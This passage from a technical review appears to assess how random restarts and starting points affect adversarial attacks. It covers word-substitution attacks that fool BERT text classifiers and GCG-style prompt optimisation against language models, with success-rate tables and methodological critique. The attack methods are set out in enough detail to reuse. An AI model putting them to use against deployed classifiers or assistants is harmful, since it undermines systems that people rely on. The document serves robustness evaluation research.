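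Another projection reduces the remaining uncertainty, measured by the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. The index is 0 if a single token has all the weight and higher if several share it. For weights of 0.75 and 0.25, it is 0.375. If the attacker sets a limit of 0.18, the projection moves the weights away from an equal split until they reach 0.9 and 0.1. The mixture is then much closer to A, so a successful attack is less likely to fail when it replaces the mixture with the highest-weighted token. In one case, the two projections together narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10.

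The attack turns its weights into a text after every step and keeps the text with the lowest loss, since the final step may give a better mixture but a worse text. Geisler and colleagues still found effective texts much harder to obtain than effective mixtures, and the attack sometimes went many steps without finding a better text. After too many such steps, it resumes from the best solution so far (a warm start) rather than restarting from a new random point.

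Geisler and colleagues also start from random weights, so restarting means drawing new weights. How much this helps depends on how the attacker draws them. A uniformly random point on a simplex with 65,000 corners gives every token a tiny weight. The weighted average of the embeddings is then almost the same each time, because it lies only about 1/250 as far from the vocabulary's mean embedding as a typical token does. Such starts would resemble Tashiro and colleagues' noisy images, which had different pixels but nearly the same logits. Choosing a random token for each position and giving it most of the weight would make the starts far more varied.

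### Choosing where and what to replace

Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, combine a relaxation with a limit on the number of changes. Their attack has separate variables for where to change the text and what to insert. The site variable zᵢ is 1 if the attack replaces token i and 0 if it keeps it. The replacement variable uᵢⱼ is 1 for the candidate that would go there and 0 for the others. The token at position i becomes

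xᵢ′ = (1 − zᵢ) · xᵢ + zᵢ · Σⱼ uᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ

where xᵢ is the original token and sᵢⱼ is its j-th candidate. At most k of the site variables may be 1, and k is a quarter of the number of words in Hou and colleagues' experiments.

A masked language model proposes the candidates from the context of the original sentence. TextGrad then removes antonyms, very common words and pieces of words from the candidates, and it replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the sentence. Every replacement therefore comes from this filtered list, whereas the nearest-word method may turn any changed embedding into an unsuitable word.

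TextGrad treats the relaxed variables z̃ and ũ, which can take any value from 0 to 1, as probabilities. If z̃ᵢ is 0.7, TextGrad replaces token i with probability 0.7 each time it samples a text, and it draws the replacement according to the values of ũ at that position. At each step, the attack samples 20 texts, computes the gradient of the loss for each and averages the gradients. The model therefore always receives real tokens, whereas in GBDA it receives mixtures of tokens. The gradients are still approximations, because they treat the choices as continuous.

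The loss for fooling the model is

max( Z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ, 0 )

where Z_y is the logit of the model's original prediction y and the inner maximum is over the other classes. It reaches zero when the attack succeeds. TextGrad adds a penalty for replacements that make the sentence less natural:

Σᵢ zᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ ( m(sᵢⱼ) − m(xᵢ) )

Here m is the masked language model's loss for a token in that position, which is high for words that do not fit. Once the text fools the attacked model, only this penalty remains, so further steps can make the sentence more fluent. With cross-entropy, those steps would keep increasing the attacked model's error instead.

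The attack lowers the total loss with the updates

z̃ₜ = Proj₁( z̃ₜ₋₁ − η · g_z )

ũₜ = Proj₂( ũₜ₋₁ − η · g_u )

where g_z and g_u are the averaged gradients, rescaled to length 1, and η is the step size. Proj₂ is the projection onto the probability simplex, here with one simplex of candidates for each position.

Proj₁ keeps the site variables between 0 and 1 and their sum at or below k. It first clips each value to [0, 1]. If the sum is still above k, it subtracts the same amount μ from each of the original values and clips again, choosing μ so that the sum is exactly k. Suppose k = 2 and a step gives 1.3, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2. Clipping gives 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 2.3. With μ = 0.15, the result is 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 2.

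This limits the expected number of replacements, not the number in each sampled text. If a 20-word sentence has a limit of 5 and every z̃ᵢ is 0.25, about 38% of samples replace more than 5 words. An attacker who wants a strict limit has to reject those samples.

After 20 steps, TextGrad samples another 20 texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the model. If all 20 fail, it restarts with different values of z̃ and ũ, up to ten times. New site variables can move the search to other parts of the sentence, and new replacement variables can favour other words, so these restarts are more likely to produce different texts than adding small noise to the original embeddings. Restarting raised the success rate by two to six percentage points on Hou and colleagues' five datasets.

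### Few texts or trillions

The toy example suggests that restarts should help less on text than on images, because discretisation can turn many end points into a few texts. But the example uses a vocabulary of three words and a text of one word. In a 20-word sentence, there are 15,504 ways to choose 5 words to change. With 50 candidates for each chosen word, there are 50⁵, or 312.5 million, ways to replace them, so changing exactly 5 words gives about 4.8 trillion possible texts.

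Most of these texts will be clumsy or change the meaning. But if only one in a million fooled the model and kept the original meaning, there would still be about 4.8 million solutions. So if one run ends in a poor text, a run from a different start could still find a good one.

Filters reduce the number of possible texts but often leave many. If only 10 of the 20 words can be changed and each has 10 suitable candidates, there are still about 25 million ways to change 5 of them. Stricter conditions can leave almost no texts, as in the HotFlip experiment with whole words, where one or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 2% of the sentences.

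How much extra restarts help depends on how many different solutions the runs reach, rather than on the size of the search space. For a CIFAR-10 image with an ε of 8, each of the 3,072 colour values can be any of up to 17 whole numbers. That allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, far more than 4.8 trillion texts, yet extra restarts often add little against adversarially trained networks.

An evaluator can measure this by counting the distinct texts that a set of restarts produces for each input. Suppose 20 restarts produce only two texts, and neither fools the model. Probably no more than about 15% of starts lead to any other text, so another 20 restarts will mostly repeat those two. If the 20 restarts produce 20 different texts, discretisation has not mapped them to the same text, and further restarts will probably keep producing new ones. All of them may still fail, so the evaluator also needs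 to count the distinct texts that fool the model.

For GBDA and TextGrad, the count has to separate the effect of restarts from the effect of sampling. Twenty texts sampled from one set of probabilities can show how varied the sampling is, but not how much the starting point matters. Taking the most probable text from each run would isolate the effect of the starting points. Counting the distinct sampled texts within each run, then across all runs, would show how many new texts a restart adds.

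Two texts can also differ only trivially. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the only change was an inverted exclamation mark in place of the final full stop. Runs that differ only in such details would raise the count without exploring other words. Recording which positions changed, and how far apart the model's logits are for the resulting texts, would show whether this had happened.

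## Restarts in word-substitution attacks

The most direct test of whether restarts help word-substitution attacks is from 2022. Hou and colleagues turned off restarts in TextGrad, their relaxation-based attack, and measured how much its success rate fell.

### What restarts added to TextGrad

TextGrad restarts up to ten times when a run of 20 gradient steps and 20 sampled texts fails. Hou and colleagues used it to attack BERT models with ordinary rather than adversarial training, and let it change at most a quarter of the words.

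The experiments used five datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, which the model labels positive or negative, and AG News contains news items, which it labels by topic. The other three contain pairs of texts. In MNLI and RTE, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question. The attack may change only one text in each pair.

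The table gives attack success rates. In the "no sampling" column, Hou and colleagues also switched off the random sampling that TextGrad uses to estimate its gradients. The last column covers only the inputs that survived one run and gives the share of them that restarts then broke.

| Dataset | With restarts | One run | One run, no sampling | Survivors broken by restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
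| SST-2 | 93.51% | 90.27% | 78.30% | 33% |
| MNLI | 94.08% | 91.90% | 85.44% | 27% |
| RTE | 71.91% | 67.42% | 58.99% | 14% |
| QNLI | 70.48% | 65.26% | 55.05% | 15% |
| AG News | 74.51% | 68.87% | 54.23% | 18% |

The gain from restarts was largest on AG News, at 5.6 points, but restarts broke the largest share of the remaining inputs on SST-2, where few had survived a single run. The RTE result rests on very little data. Its percentages are consistent with a test on 178 inputs, and if that was the test size, restarts broke only eight more inputs than a single run.

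Most of the RTE survivors must have been very hard to break. If each had a 10% chance of breaking in any one run, nine more runs would have broken about 61% of them, not 14%. Some may have had no adversarial text within the limits of the attack. An evaluator could check this for short texts by testing every possible text. In an eight-word sentence, for example, TextGrad may change up to two words. If four of the words are replaceable and each has 50 candidates, there are only 15,200 texts to test.

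Sampling seems to matter more than restarts, since removing it weakened the attack by a further 6.5 to 14.6 points. However, Hou and colleagues removed sampling only after removing restarts. With restarts, later runs might succeed on some of the inputs that the attack misses without sampling. Sampling also takes a lot of extra computation, at 400 gradients per run, which may account for part of its benefit.

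### New starting points or more computation

The same problem affects the result for restarts. Each restart adds 20 steps and 20 sampled texts as well as a new starting point. To isolate the effect of the starting point, Hou and colleagues would have needed to compare ten short runs with one run that has the same total budget of 200 steps and 200 final texts. If the long run broke as many inputs, the new starting points would have added nothing. A run of 20 steps followed by 200 final texts would show how much the attack gains just by drawing more texts from the same probabilities.

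Extra computation seems to help even without restarts. TextGrad's success rate rose with the number of steps. T-PGD, an attack by Yuan and colleagues that changes embeddings and decodes them with a language model, succeeded against XLNet on 89.27% of film-review sentences with a limit of 500 steps per run, and on 97.29% with a higher limit. This gain was larger than the gain from restarts for TextGrad on any dataset.

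The closest thing to a long single run in Hou and colleagues' comparison is GBDA, Guo and colleagues' attack, which takes 100 steps and samples up to 100 texts. It did slightly better than one run of TextGrad on MNLI (93.37%), RTE (68.20%) and AG News (70.28%), but worse on SST-2 and QNLI. However, the comparison is not clean, because GBDA has no fixed limit on the number of words it changes. On SST-2, raising TextGrad's limit from 20% to 25% of the words increased its success rate by 4.8 points, more than the 3.2 points gained from the restarts.

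It is also unclear how much computation the restarts took. Hou and colleagues report an average of about 1.6 to 1.8 restarts. This cannot be the average over all RTE inputs, because the 28% that survived all ten restarts would alone add 2.8 to it. The figure would fit SST-2 and MNLI if it counted every run, including the first, since the average there would then be between about 1.6 and 1.9 runs per input with failures included. Counted the same way, RTE would need at least 3.5 runs per input, so the restarts would have more than tripled the computation for a gain of 4.5 points.

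The experiment also leaves out adversarially trained text models, the closest counterparts of the image classifiers whose accuracy barely falls with more restarts. Hou and colleagues trained one such model, using a weaker version of TextGrad with five steps and no restarts. Against the full attack with ten restarts, its robust accuracy on SST-2 was 50.6%, compared with 6.0% for the ordinary model. They don't report the adversarially trained model's accuracy against a single run.

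### Better searches from one starting point

If a run fails because its search is poor, a better search from the original text might succeed on the same inputs without restarts. Hou and colleagues' greedy baseline is a first comparison with TextGrad because both choose from the same candidate words. The baseline ranks words by their importance to the prediction, then replaces each in that order with the candidate that most harms the model's prediction.

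On QNLI, the greedy baseline succeeded on 67.95% of the inputs, more than one run of TextGrad (65.26%) but less than TextGrad with restarts (70.48%). On the other four datasets, its success rate was 2.5 to 8.5 points lower than that of one TextGrad run. These results are weak evidence against restarts, but the baseline is also a weak search, because it ranks the words once and never revises a replacement.

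Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, tested a stronger search that also starts from the original text and makes no random choices. At each step it tries every possible single-word change, including restoring an original word or swapping one replacement for another. It keeps the best change and stops when none improves the attack. Against BERT on film reviews, this local search succeeded on 92.94% of the inputs, compared with 78.59% for word ranking with the same candidates and constraints. This reduced the number of failures by two thirds, but the search needed an average of 614 queries to the model instead of 128.

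Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared more searches while keeping the allowed replacements fixed. They objected that many papers introduce a new search together with looser constraints, so readers cannot tell which raised the success rate. Their "greedy" search tests every allowed replacement at every position before each change. A beam search with a width of 8 does the same but keeps the eight best texts at each stage. Both are deterministic, so rerunning them from the original text gives the same result.

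They also tested particle swarm optimisation (PSO), which keeps a population of 60 altered texts and changes them partly at random and partly towards the best texts found so far. The next table gives success rates against BERT with three sources of replacement words: neighbours in an embedding space, the HowNet dictionary and the WordNet dictionary. The film reviews are short, and the Yelp reviews are usually much longer.

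| Texts and source of words | Greedy | Beam of 8 | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, embeddings | 20.6% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Film reviews, HowNet | 78.6% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| Film reviews, WordNet | 59.4% | 65.8% | 65.4% |
| Yelp, embeddings | 39.5% | 42.7% | 47.2% |
| Yelp, HowNet | 93.2% | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| Yelp, WordNet | 63.2% | 67.3% | 74.9% |

On film reviews, the beam and PSO were within about a point of each other, so a random search added little to a good deterministic one. On Yelp, PSO did up to 7.6 points better, but made about three times as many queries in that case. Longer texts offer more combinations of replacements, and a beam that keeps only eight texts can miss some that work. Random starts may therefore be more useful on long texts.

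The source of the substitute words made a much larger difference than the search method. Greedy search succeeded on 20.6% of the film reviews with embedding neighbours and on 78.6% with HowNet. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) attributes the low figure to the small number of neighbours. Under the similarity threshold that Yoo and colleagues used, a word in the vocabulary has only 0.72 allowed substitutes on average, and most words have none. If the words of a 20-word sentence were typical, about five of them would have two or three substitutes each, giving roughly a thousand possible texts before the attack applies its other filters.

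Repeated attempts soon run out of new texts when there are so few to choose from. Berger and colleagues tested this with a simple attack that goes through the words in random order, tries one random substitute for each and keeps those that help. They compared a single pass with a version that keeps making passes until it succeeds or reaches a limit. On film reviews with the filters on, the extra passes raised the success rate from 11.5% to 17.3%, succeeding on 7% of the reviews where the first pass had failed. Without the filters, the rate rose from 68.3% to 98.7%, and the extra passes succeeded on 96% of the first pass's failures.

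These further passes continue from the current text, so they resemble a longer run more than a restart. The version without filters also changed more than a third of the words on average, which probably damaged the meaning. Even so, the contrast suggests that a gain from restarts on text means little unless the evaluator also states which replacements the attack allowed.

There is also a theoretical reason why a greedy search can miss solutions. It has a performance guarantee if each replacement adds less to the attack the more words the attacker has already replaced, a property called submodularity. Liu and colleagues checked 300 inputs from three datasets and found this property in only one. Two replacements can therefore work well together even if neither looks promising alone, and a random start may include such a pair.

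### Estimating restart gains from repeated runs

Liu and colleagues ran PSO ten times on each dataset to get a reliable average. They do not report how many inputs PSO broke in at least one run, but the spread between runs gives a rough estimate of what a second run would add.

If a single run breaks an input with chance p, the first run misses it and the second breaks it with chance (1 − p)p. The expected gain from a second run is the average of p(1 − p) over all n inputs. The same quantity determines how much the success rate varies from run to run. If s is the standard deviation of the success rate, written as a fraction, then

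expected gain from a second run = n · s²

If the same inputs break in every run, every p is 0 or 1, so the success rate never varies and a second run adds nothing. The more the broken inputs differ between runs, the more the success rate varies and the more a second run finds. The formula assumes that attacks on different inputs succeed or fail independently within a run and that only the random choices change between runs.

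For SST-2 and BERT, n is 1,198 and s is 0.0007, which gives an expected gain of about 0.0006 (0.06 percentage points). The table shows the formula's result for all six PSO experiments. IMDB contains film reviews, SNLI contains pairs of sentences like those in MNLI, and BiLSTM is an older type of text model.

| Texts and model | Inputs | PSO, average and spread | Estimated gain from a second run | Local search |
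|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 2,719 | 99.84% ± 0.04 | 0.04 points | 99.93% |
| IMDB, BERT | 2,707 | 94.78% ± 0.44 | 5.2 points | 94.16% |
| SST-2, BiLSTM | 1,180 | 93.71% ± 0.17 | 0.3 points | 94.07% |
| SST-2, BERT | 1,198 | 89.40% ± 0.07 | 0.06 points | 89.57% |
| SNLI, BiLSTM | 2,210 | 72.83% ± 0.42 | 3.9 points | 74.71% |
| SNLI, BERT | 2,287 | 76.39% ± 0.20 | 0.9 points | 76.43% |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the true gain could be anywhere from half to about three times the estimate. The estimate for BERT on IMDB is slightly above 4.9 points, the largest gain possible at that success rate. Still, the differences between the rows are far larger than this uncertainty.

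On SST-2, PSO must have succeeded on nearly the same sentences every time it attacked BERT. Local search, a different method, had almost the same success rate, so the remaining sentences may have no adversarial version within the allowed replacements. On IMDB, though, a second run might have succeeded on most of the reviews where the first failed. This IMDB experiment was also the only one of Liu and colleagues' 26 in which local search did worse than the attack's original search.

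On SNLI with the BiLSTM model, local search gained 1.9 points over the average PSO run while using 246 queries per input instead of 2,931. Restarting PSO once might have gained twice as much, but it would have taken far more queries.

These estimates apply to PSO but not to TextGrad, which uses gradients and different candidate words. Hou and colleagues could have made the same calculation for TextGrad by running it several times without restarts and reporting how much the results varied.

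### Repeated attempts since 2022

No paper on word-substitution attacks from 2023 to 2026 seems to report success rate by number of restarts. Several of the attacks rely on random search or repeated attempts, but each changes something else at the same time.

*Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023) and *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) both attribute their high success rates partly to random search, arguing that deterministic searches can get stuck in local optima. The argument is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of random search. The attack in *Frauds Bargain Attack* can also insert and remove words, so it has more texts to choose from than attacks that only substitute words.

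*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an attack-competition entry that runs the existing BERT-Attack up to five times. The first run uses 36 candidates for each word, and each later run adds 36 more. The entry then applies a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates altered texts, to the cases that still fail. Later successes may therefore come from the added candidates or the genetic algorithm rather than from repeating the attack.

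*HQA-Attack* (2024) uses random starts for a different purpose, to find a first text that fools the model. The attacker sees only the predicted class, so there is no score to guide the search. The attack replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the prediction changes. The resulting text usually differs a lot from the original, so the attack then puts original words back and looks for closer substitutes. Even when the first start has fooled the model, a second could lead to a text closer to the original, but the success rate would not measure this improvement.

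The most recent example, in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), is a genetic algorithm that starts from a population of texts with up to five random replacements each. It lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%, while an earlier attack, BAE, lowered it to 36.5%. However, it changed 21% of the words, compared with 14% for BAE. In early trials of up to 100 generations, Singh and colleagues saw no improvement after the 20th. Restarting from a new random population might help at that point, but they do not report testing this.

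A fair test would count successes at a fixed number of queries. Yoo and colleagues did this for their searches, with budgets of up to 20,000 queries per Yelp review. They found that word ranking succeeded most often at small budgets, but greedy and beam search did better at larger ones. *BufferSearch* (2023) also compares attacks at several query budgets. Adding a search that restarts after every 500 queries to such a comparison would show whether restarts are worth the queries they use.

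### Valid attacks or changed labels

In all these success rates, an attack succeeds as soon as the prediction changes, even if the replacements have changed what the text means. Hou and colleagues took 100 film-review sentences on which both TextGrad and a version of BAE had succeeded, and asked four annotators to label the 200 altered sentences. On average, the annotators gave the original label to 43.5% of TextGrad's sentences and 39.75% of BAE's.

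Because there were only two labels, the annotators agreed with the classifier's supposedly wrong answer more often than with the original label. Hou and colleagues did not have them label the unaltered sentences, so some of the disagreement may come from carelessness or from sentences that were hard to judge. But in Yuan and colleagues' similar test, judges labelled 92% of the unaltered SST-2 sentences correctly, so such mistakes probably explain only a small part of the disagreement.

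The check does not show whether restarts find valid attacks or just more sentences with a changed meaning. Restarts accounted for about 3.5% of TextGrad's successes on SST-2, so a random sample of 100 would contain only three or four sentences that needed a restart. The actual sample probably contained fewer, because it included only sentences that both attacks had broken, which tend to be easier to attack.

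Later successes could well be less valid than early ones. A sentence may survive the first run because its sentiment is so clear that only a change of meaning will alter the prediction. It may also survive because the first run happened to choose the wrong words, and then a later success could be as valid as any other. To test these explanations, researchers would need to compare annotators' labels for successes from first and later runs, without telling the annotators which run each came from.

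Restarts might matter more than they seem to now if only valid attacks counted. One run of TextGrad fools BERT on 90% of the SST-2 sentences, leaving 10% for later runs. If annotators accept 43.5% of the altered texts, the run has produced a valid attack on only about 39% of the sentences, leaving 61%. But TextGrad doesn't retry the sentences where its attack was invalid, because it stops restarting as soon as the prediction changes, even if the meaning of the text has changed too.

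Checking every text by hand would be slow, so evaluators usually rely on stricter limits. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (2023), for example, uses the degree of change to control whether altered texts remain valid. When Hou and colleagues allowed TextGrad to change only 10% of the words instead of 25%, its success rate on SST-2 fell from 93.51% to 56.78%, even with restarts. They did not measure the restarts' contribution at the lower limit, where the attack fails on many more sentences but each sentence has far fewer possible replacements.

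## Starting points in prompt optimisation for language models

Unlike a word-substitution attack, which starts from an existing text, prompt optimisation produces a new text from scratch, so the researcher has to choose where the search begins. Many of its uses are unrelated to attacks. Researchers use it to find texts that strongly activate part of a model, which helps them work out what that part responds to. They also use it to reconstruct an unknown prompt from a model's answers, or to find a text that makes a model answer in German.

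### A search that stays in words

Many of these studies use greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, or a variant of it. As *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) explains, GCG starts from an arbitrary prompt with a fixed number of tokens. At each step it uses gradients, as HotFlip does, to shortlist the most promising single-token swaps for every position. Because the gradient only approximates a swap's effect on the loss, GCG then draws a random sample of swaps from the shortlist, runs the model on each altered prompt and keeps the prompt with the lowest loss.

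GCG tests only prompts made of real tokens, so its result needs no conversion into tokens at the end. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) optimised 20 continuous vectors to make small language models answer English prompts in German. The vectors worked on up to 29 of 30 prompts, but when Akar converted them to text by replacing each with the nearest token, the text worked on none.

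The random sampling also means that two GCG runs from the same prompt can end differently, unlike two PGD runs from the same point. How much chance matters depends on the settings. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) used ten-token prompts with 512 shortlisted replacements per token, for a total of 5,120 possible swaps, and tested 32 per step. Akar's search also had 5,120 possible swaps, from 20 positions with 256 replacements each, but tested 512 per step.

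Cardoso and colleagues also checked how well the gradient ranks swaps. Among the 1,024 swaps it ranked highest, helpful ones were almost as common near the bottom as near the top, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. So a run's success can depend on whether it happens to draw one of a few very good swaps.

### New starts or new luck

A second GCG run may succeed where the first failed because it started from a different prompt, or because it happened to sample better token swaps. Choosing a better starting prompt helps even with a single run.

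Suppose that a run succeeds with probability 0.6 from half of all random starting prompts and with probability 0.2 from the other half. The table gives the chance that at least one run succeeds.

| Starting prompt | 1 run | 3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A new random start for each run | 40% | 78.4% |
| One random start for all runs | 40% | 71.2% |
| A start known to be one of the better half | 60% | 93.6% |

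With new starts, each run fails with probability 0.6 on average, so three runs all fail with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. With one start for all runs, the chance that all three fail is 0.4³ for a good start and 0.8³ for a bad one, which averages 28.8%. New starts do better here because reusing one start can mean using a bad one every time. But repeating the random search accounts for 31.2 of the 38.4 percentage points gained by running it three times with new starts. If the start made no difference, the first two rows would be the same.

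Comparing one run with several runs from new random starts therefore measures the combined effect of new starting values and new random samples. TextGrad's restarts have the same problem because each one changes both. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) measures how much text a model has memorised by looking for the shortest prompt that reproduces a given passage. After each failure, it restarts GCG from new random tokens but also makes the prompt five tokens longer, so a later success may be due to the extra length.

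To separate the effects, a researcher has to run the search several times from each of several starting prompts.

### Prompts that activate a chosen feature

Cardoso and colleagues did this on a small scale with Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. They searched for prompts that activate particular features of the model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activations down into many directions, each of which ideally stands for one concept. To compare features, they divided the activation each prompt produced by the highest activation recorded for that feature on any text in a large dataset. A ratio above 1 means that the prompt activated the feature more strongly than any text in the dataset did.

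In their main comparison, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG from the same six starting prompts on each of 486 features. A prompt written by a language model had the highest average result, and a string of random tokens had the lowest. They then ran GCG three times from each of these two prompts on 50 features, mostly ones that had been difficult for GCG. These 50 came from the last three of the six layers in the main comparison.

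Runs from the same starting prompt often produced very different results. For the median feature, the best and worst runs from one prompt differed by 0.20 on the ratio scale. If the results spread evenly around their average, a researcher could typically gain about 0.10 over that average by running the same prompt three times and keeping the best result.

The model-written start did better than the random one in 62% of configurations. This is modest evidence for the advantage, which Cardoso and colleagues call consistent. If each feature counts as one configuration, the model-written start won on 31 of 50, and a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight if neither start were better. The test also used only one prompt of each kind, the best and worst of six, so a typical model-written prompt may have a smaller advantage over a typical string of random tokens.

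*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports 60 runs of EPO, a variant of GCG, on one neuron of Pythia-12B, an open language model. Each run started from new random tokens and optimised eight prompts at once, each for a different balance between activating the neuron and reading like natural text. The highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

That difference matters because the neuron responded almost only to phrases such as "for example" above an activation of 5, while many unrelated texts produced activations up to 5. Someone who ran the search once and reached 2.4 could easily have misjudged what the neuron does. At about 200 seconds per run, all 60 runs would take more than three hours on one graphics processor. The runs also differed in the swaps they drew, so the range of activations does not show how much the starting tokens mattered.

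EPO also has a step that Thompson and colleagues call a "restart", in which it discards all but one of its current prompts and continues from the one left. This is closer to a warm start than to a fresh run. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) report in *ContextBench* that EPO often gets stuck in local minima even with these restarts.

Keeping several searches separate may work better. In Cardoso and colleagues' main comparison, plain GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63.2% of the features. They suggest that EPO soon fills its six places with minor variations of one prompt, while their version of GCG improves six prompts independently. However, EPO also has to keep its prompts fluent, and the comparison did not score fluency.

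ADAPT keeps three separate groups of prompts and spends part of its computation on finding good starts, much as Output Diversified Initialization does for images. It builds the starting prompts token by token with a beam search, choosing those that already activate the target feature. ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of the features, but it also uses a language model to suggest some of the swaps, so the improvement can't be attributed to better starts alone.

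### A readable start for German answers

Changing the starting prompt had almost no effect in Akar's test. Akar's thesis is about whether text can replace a steering vector, which is a vector added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Akar searched for 20 tokens that, when placed after a prompt, produce nearly the same activations as the vector would. For the German task, Akar normally started the search from a row of x's, but in this test started it from a readable request to answer in German.

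Akar ran one 250-step search per prompt from each start, using the same 30 prompts and one random seed. The last column of the table gives the largest number of additional prompts on which a better start could have succeeded.

| Model | Row of x's | Readable request | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.67% | 86.67% | 4 prompts |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 100% | None |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.67% | 90.00% | 1 prompt |
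| Qwen3-4B | 96.67% | 93.33% | 1 prompt |

The readable start succeeded on two fewer prompts than the row of x's on one model and on one fewer on another. Over all four models, it succeeded 111 times out of 120, compared with 114 for the row of x's. This is good evidence that the readable start did not do much harm, but there was little room to see whether it could help, because the row of x's failed only six times. Even 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

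On Gemma-2-2B, there may have been less room for improvement than the table suggests. Adding the steering vector directly produced German answers on only 27 of the 30 prompts, and the search reached 26. A search that imitates the vector is unlikely to do much better than the vector itself, although the continuous vectors reached 28 at the same steering strength.

A weaker steering vector would have made the task harder and the test more informative. At half the strength, the search from the row of x's succeeded on only 16 of 30 prompts on Gemma-2-2B, and a better start might have succeeded on some of the other 14. Results also varied more at this strength. Higher numerical precision raised the successes from 16 to 21, a difference Akar considers no larger than the usual variation between random seeds, so a test at this strength would need several seeds for each start.

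Measuring success only after 250 steps may also have hidden an advantage of the readable start. In a related experiment, Akar found that the loss changed little after the first 100 steps, so a readable start could have reached a good solution sooner and still ended with the same success rate.

Another of Akar's experiments suggests that readable text can help when the task is harder. The search had to find a single text that worked on 20 training prompts, and Akar then tested that text on 30 new ones. On Gemma-2-2B, an uninterrupted search succeeded on 22 of the new prompts. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the half-finished text into readable language after 125 steps and the search continued from there, it succeeded on 29. When a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, did the rewriting, it succeeded on 25. Rewriting the text only at the end gave 21 successes with GPT-5.5 and none with Llama, so continuing the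 search after the rewrite was important.

The rewritten text was a warm start because it built on what the search had already found. Akar did not compare it with a random start at the same point, which might also have helped the search escape a local minimum. Akar used only one seed, so part of the gain may also be luck. On Llama-3.2-3B, the uninterrupted search had already succeeded on 29 of 30 new prompts, and the rewriting raised this to all 30.

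Difficulty can vary just as much within a single task. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the exact input of a small language model from its output. Their method, SODA, optimises a relaxation of the tokens and restarts from a random point if it has found no exact match after a set number of steps. It recovered every random input of up to three tokens but only 13.6% of those with ten. A comparison of starting points on the short inputs would have found no difference, even if the starting point mattered for the long ones.

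SODA's first attempt always starts with every token equally likely and makes no random choices, so any input it recovers later needed a restart. This makes it unusually suitable for measuring what restarts add. Skapars and colleagues say that multiple restarts allowed it to recover natural sentences of up to 17 tokens.

### Starts that contain part of the answer

*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) shows the clearest benefit from a better starting point. The researchers collected 100 responses from the language model Vicuna-7B to each of 100 ordinary instructions, then used GCG to search for a prompt that would make the same responses likely. They compared starting the search from arbitrary tokens with starting it from a guess by GPT-4, which had seen the responses. Starting from the guess gave the closer match on 90 of the 100 instructions, far more than chance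 would explain.

GPT-4's guesses alone were about as good as the prompts that GCG found from arbitrary tokens, so a search that started from a guess began roughly where the other search ended. The quality of the guesses also helps explain why the advantage was so much larger than in Cardoso and colleagues' test. GPT-4 wrote a new guess for every instruction, whereas Cardoso and colleagues used the same model-written text for every feature, so it contained no information about the feature they were looking for.

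More steps might have closed part of the gap. In *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026), which optimises inputs that can identify an image generator, a warm start made the search faster, but random starts also succeeded after more steps. That search optimises embeddings directly and never converts them into words, so it may recover from a poor start more easily than GCG. When the number of steps is fixed, a good starting point can matter a great deal. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) also measured a higher success rate when they reused earlier solutions as starting points.

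A better start can also change what kind of prompt the search finds without improving the loss. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) used GCG to reconstruct questions from their answers on 371 question-answer pairs. Its warm starts came from a model trained to write a question backwards from its answer. Starting from random tokens, GCG already found prompts that made the answer more probable than the real question did. The warm start hardly changed this probability, but it made the prompts more fluent.

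When Nando Tezoh and colleagues added a reward for fluency to the loss, the warm start made the prompts much more fluent still, but the answers became less probable. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for someone who wants to read the reconstructed question, but the warm start would have looked harmful in a comparison based only on the probability of the answer.

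## How restart counts are reported and compared

How useful restarts appear depends partly on how researchers count and report them. "PGD with 20 restarts" could mean 400 gradient computations per image if each run takes 20 steps, or 20,000 if each run takes 1,000. The reported success rate could be the average over the 20 runs or the share of images for which at least one run succeeded.

### What a full description includes

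To repeat an attack or compare it with another, a reader needs details like these: "We ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss with ε = 8/255, using 20 runs of 40 steps, each step of size 2/255. Each run started from a uniformly random point in the ε-box around the image. We stopped attacking an image once the model misclassified it, and counted it as broken if any run succeeded. We attacked all 10,000 test images, of which the model had classified 8,700 correctly."

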